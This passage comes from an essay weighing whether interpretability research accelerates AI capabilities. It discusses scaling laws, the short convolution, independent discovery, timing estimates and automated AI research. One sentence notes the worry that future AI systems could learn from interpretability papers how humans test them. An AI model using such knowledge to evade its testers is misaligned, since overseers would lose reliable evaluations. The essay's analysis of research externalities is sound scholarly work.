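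Under the broad definition, Casper's suggestion is almost certainly correct. The scaling, optimization and architecture cases are all basic machine learning research, and a rule restricting such research would apply to most of the field, whatever the researchers' motives. Under the narrow definition, whether findings about a model's internal parts speed up capabilities remains a separate question, which can't be answered with evidence from scaling laws and optimizers.

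### Whether a harmless record is reassuring

Lucius Bushnaq argued that interpretability had done so little for capabilities because its methods were very poor, which was the most worrying explanation. Bushnaq thought that reliably aligning a model or detecting deception would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, in ordinary code. Someone who could do that would probably also see how to make models much better, because people had found the current architectures mostly by guesswork. Bushnaq wanted researchers to agree on confidentiality rules before they needed them.

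Hobbhahn and Chan likewise thought that interpretability was probably useful for capabilities in proportion to how useful it was for alignment. A commenter compared interpretability to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide into one part for reactors and another for bombs.

Recent evidence suggests that at least some methods are still weak. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), researchers looked for unexpected behaviour in language models and changed the prompts to find out what caused it, then asked AI agents to predict the results. Agents with tools for reading a model's internal signals did no better than agents that only read the transcripts. This is one use of one group of tools, but it supports Bushnaq's point that a harmless record so far is little evidence of what strong methods would do.

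The prediction that strong methods would bring large gains is harder to assess. Nanda and colleagues understood their modular-addition network well enough that someone could write out its algorithm by hand, but this produced no new capability because people already knew how to do modular addition. Bushnaq's argument holds only if large models contain methods that engineers don't know, or waste resources in ways that a full explanation would reveal. Both are plausible, but the modular-addition case can't test either.

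#### The view that the record is near zero

One commenter on *Request* argued that good interpretability tools would resemble the debugging tools that speed up work in fields such as computer graphics. Another took a more reassuring view, saying that the field had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities," and asked for a single major advance in which transparency had been decisive. Someone suggested Hyena, if it lived up to its paper. The forum user Dan H also took the reassuring view elsewhere, writing that transparency research had not affected general capabilities so far and that this was evidence that it helped safety in particular.

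Attention sinks and the short convolution have made this view harder to hold since 2023, at least for transparency in general. But neither led to a huge advance, and only the short convolution is linked to safety research.

The commenter who asked for an example also proposed settling such disputes by measuring a model's general capabilities and its safety before and after using a technique, to see which had changed. This is a good test of a training method, but it would miss what happened with induction heads, because describing a mechanism doesn't change any model. The effect came later, after other people had read the description.

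#### Positions since 2024

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024) compares interpretability to the American space programme, which shared technology with nuclear missiles. It suggests that interpretability came to dominate alignment research because looking inside models helps companies improve them. One commenter replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a "major counterfactual contribution to capabilities" and that the field was popular because it offers clear projects with quick feedback. Others thought it attracted people by teaching them skills useful in well-paid engineering jobs.

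One commenter offered to bet against the claim that there had been no major contribution. The commenter argued that Chris Olah's explanations had shaped how many people think about neural networks, and that this had probably improved their decisions, much as a good algebra textbook does. The person who made the claim asked for an example and said that the most important intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere. This kind of influence is plausible but almost impossible to trace. It also fits none of the three definitions well, because it spreads a way of thinking rather than a finding.

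In 2025, Amodei argued that AI was advancing faster than interpretability, and that interpretability research had to move quickly to mature in time. This is compatible with much of what Bushnaq and Soares say, since they also want better methods, but they differ from Amodei on how freely to share them. Amodei runs a company that sells AI models, so he would benefit commercially from any capabilities that came out of this research. The Federation of American Scientists goes further, treating wider use of AI and national advantage as reasons to speed up interpretability, so its goals include an effect that Payor would call a harm.

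### How much sooner

The premise about timing depends on how much sooner a result came than it would have without a given piece of work. Independent discoveries are the best evidence of this, because they show that somebody else was close. Given the earlier work at Baidu and MIT, OpenAI probably brought the basic scaling law forward by no more than a year or two. Similarly, the designers of RWKV-4 had their own version of the short convolution.

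But finding a law and acting on it are different contributions. Baidu's group had its curves about three years before GPT-3 and didn't build a comparable model in that time. OpenAI's willingness to spend money based on its curves may have mattered more than the curves themselves. OpenAI's study also gave mistaken advice on how to divide compute, which held developers back for about two years. The study's net effect is therefore smaller than the effect of the idea that scale works.

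A comment on *Request* applies similar reasoning to safety testing. The testing organisation ARC Evals had examined whether GPT-4 could act on its own, and OpenAI described the tests when it released the model. That description may have inspired the creators of AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal by prompting itself. Because others were already building similar programs, the commenter guessed that the description sped up this work by no more than a few weeks.

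To estimate roughly how much such delays matter, suppose a finding about attention heads leads to a component that saves 10% of training compute. If the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the saving equals about five weeks of ordinary progress. If another group would otherwise have found the component a year later, the field is five weeks ahead for that year. The lead then disappears unless people have used it to discover something else.

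Even the temporary lead may shrink over time. Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation behind ARC Evals, estimated in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that each day of acceleration now is offset by about half a day of slower progress later. That would reduce the five weeks to between two and three.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, rejects the argument that pushing capabilities matters little if others will do it anyway, as falling far short of the evidence needed to justify speeding up AI. The objection has some force, because small contributions add up. If twenty groups each excuse bringing a different improvement forward by three weeks, the total is more than a year. Still, this is a reason to estimate the contributions properly, and independent discovery does make each of them smaller.

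Independent discovery reduces the credit for safety gains too. Commenters on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* mention two groups that separately found ways to steer a model by adding to its activations. If either group had not existed, alignment researchers would still have had the method at about the same time. An estimate that weighs safety gains against capabilities gains therefore has to discount both.

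Nobody has made such an estimate. In the same discussion, a critic argued that interpretability had improved alignment as rarely as it had improved capabilities, and that more people had tried to use it for capabilities. The reply was that counting fixes is unfair, because most interpretability researchers want a general understanding of models and aren't yet trying to fix particular problems. That is reasonable, but it means the safety gain is still mostly a hope. The premise about balance is the least supported of the four, and its denial is just as poorly supported.

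### When AI systems do part of the research

Participants in the 2023 debate assumed that people, rather than AI systems, would turn a finding into a better model. Hobbhahn and Chan considered that future AI systems might learn how humans test them by reading interpretability research, but not that those systems might do research themselves.

By July 2026, AI models were doing some of this work. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that OpenAI used its model Sol to cut the company's serving costs by 20%. In the same month, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki and Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter's main request doesn't address how much any one kind of human research contributes to the overall pace.

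Automated research could strengthen or weaken the premise about timing. If AI systems can test thousands of architectures and optimizers, they may soon find the improvements a human finding would have suggested, so the finding would contribute less. But the same systems can read every published paper and try ideas human engineers would have overlooked, so a larger share of findings may end up improving models. A few weeks' lead would also matter more if progress were faster.

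Researchers could test whether a finding sped up a later improvement by giving an AI system only the work published before the finding and seeing how long it takes to produce the improvement. If a system that had never read about induction heads soon proposed something like the short convolution, the discovery of those heads probably didn't speed up the convolution's development by much. The system's training text would have to end before the finding, which rules out most capable models for the cases from 2022 and earlier. It would be easier to run the test on new interpretability results before anyone publishes them.
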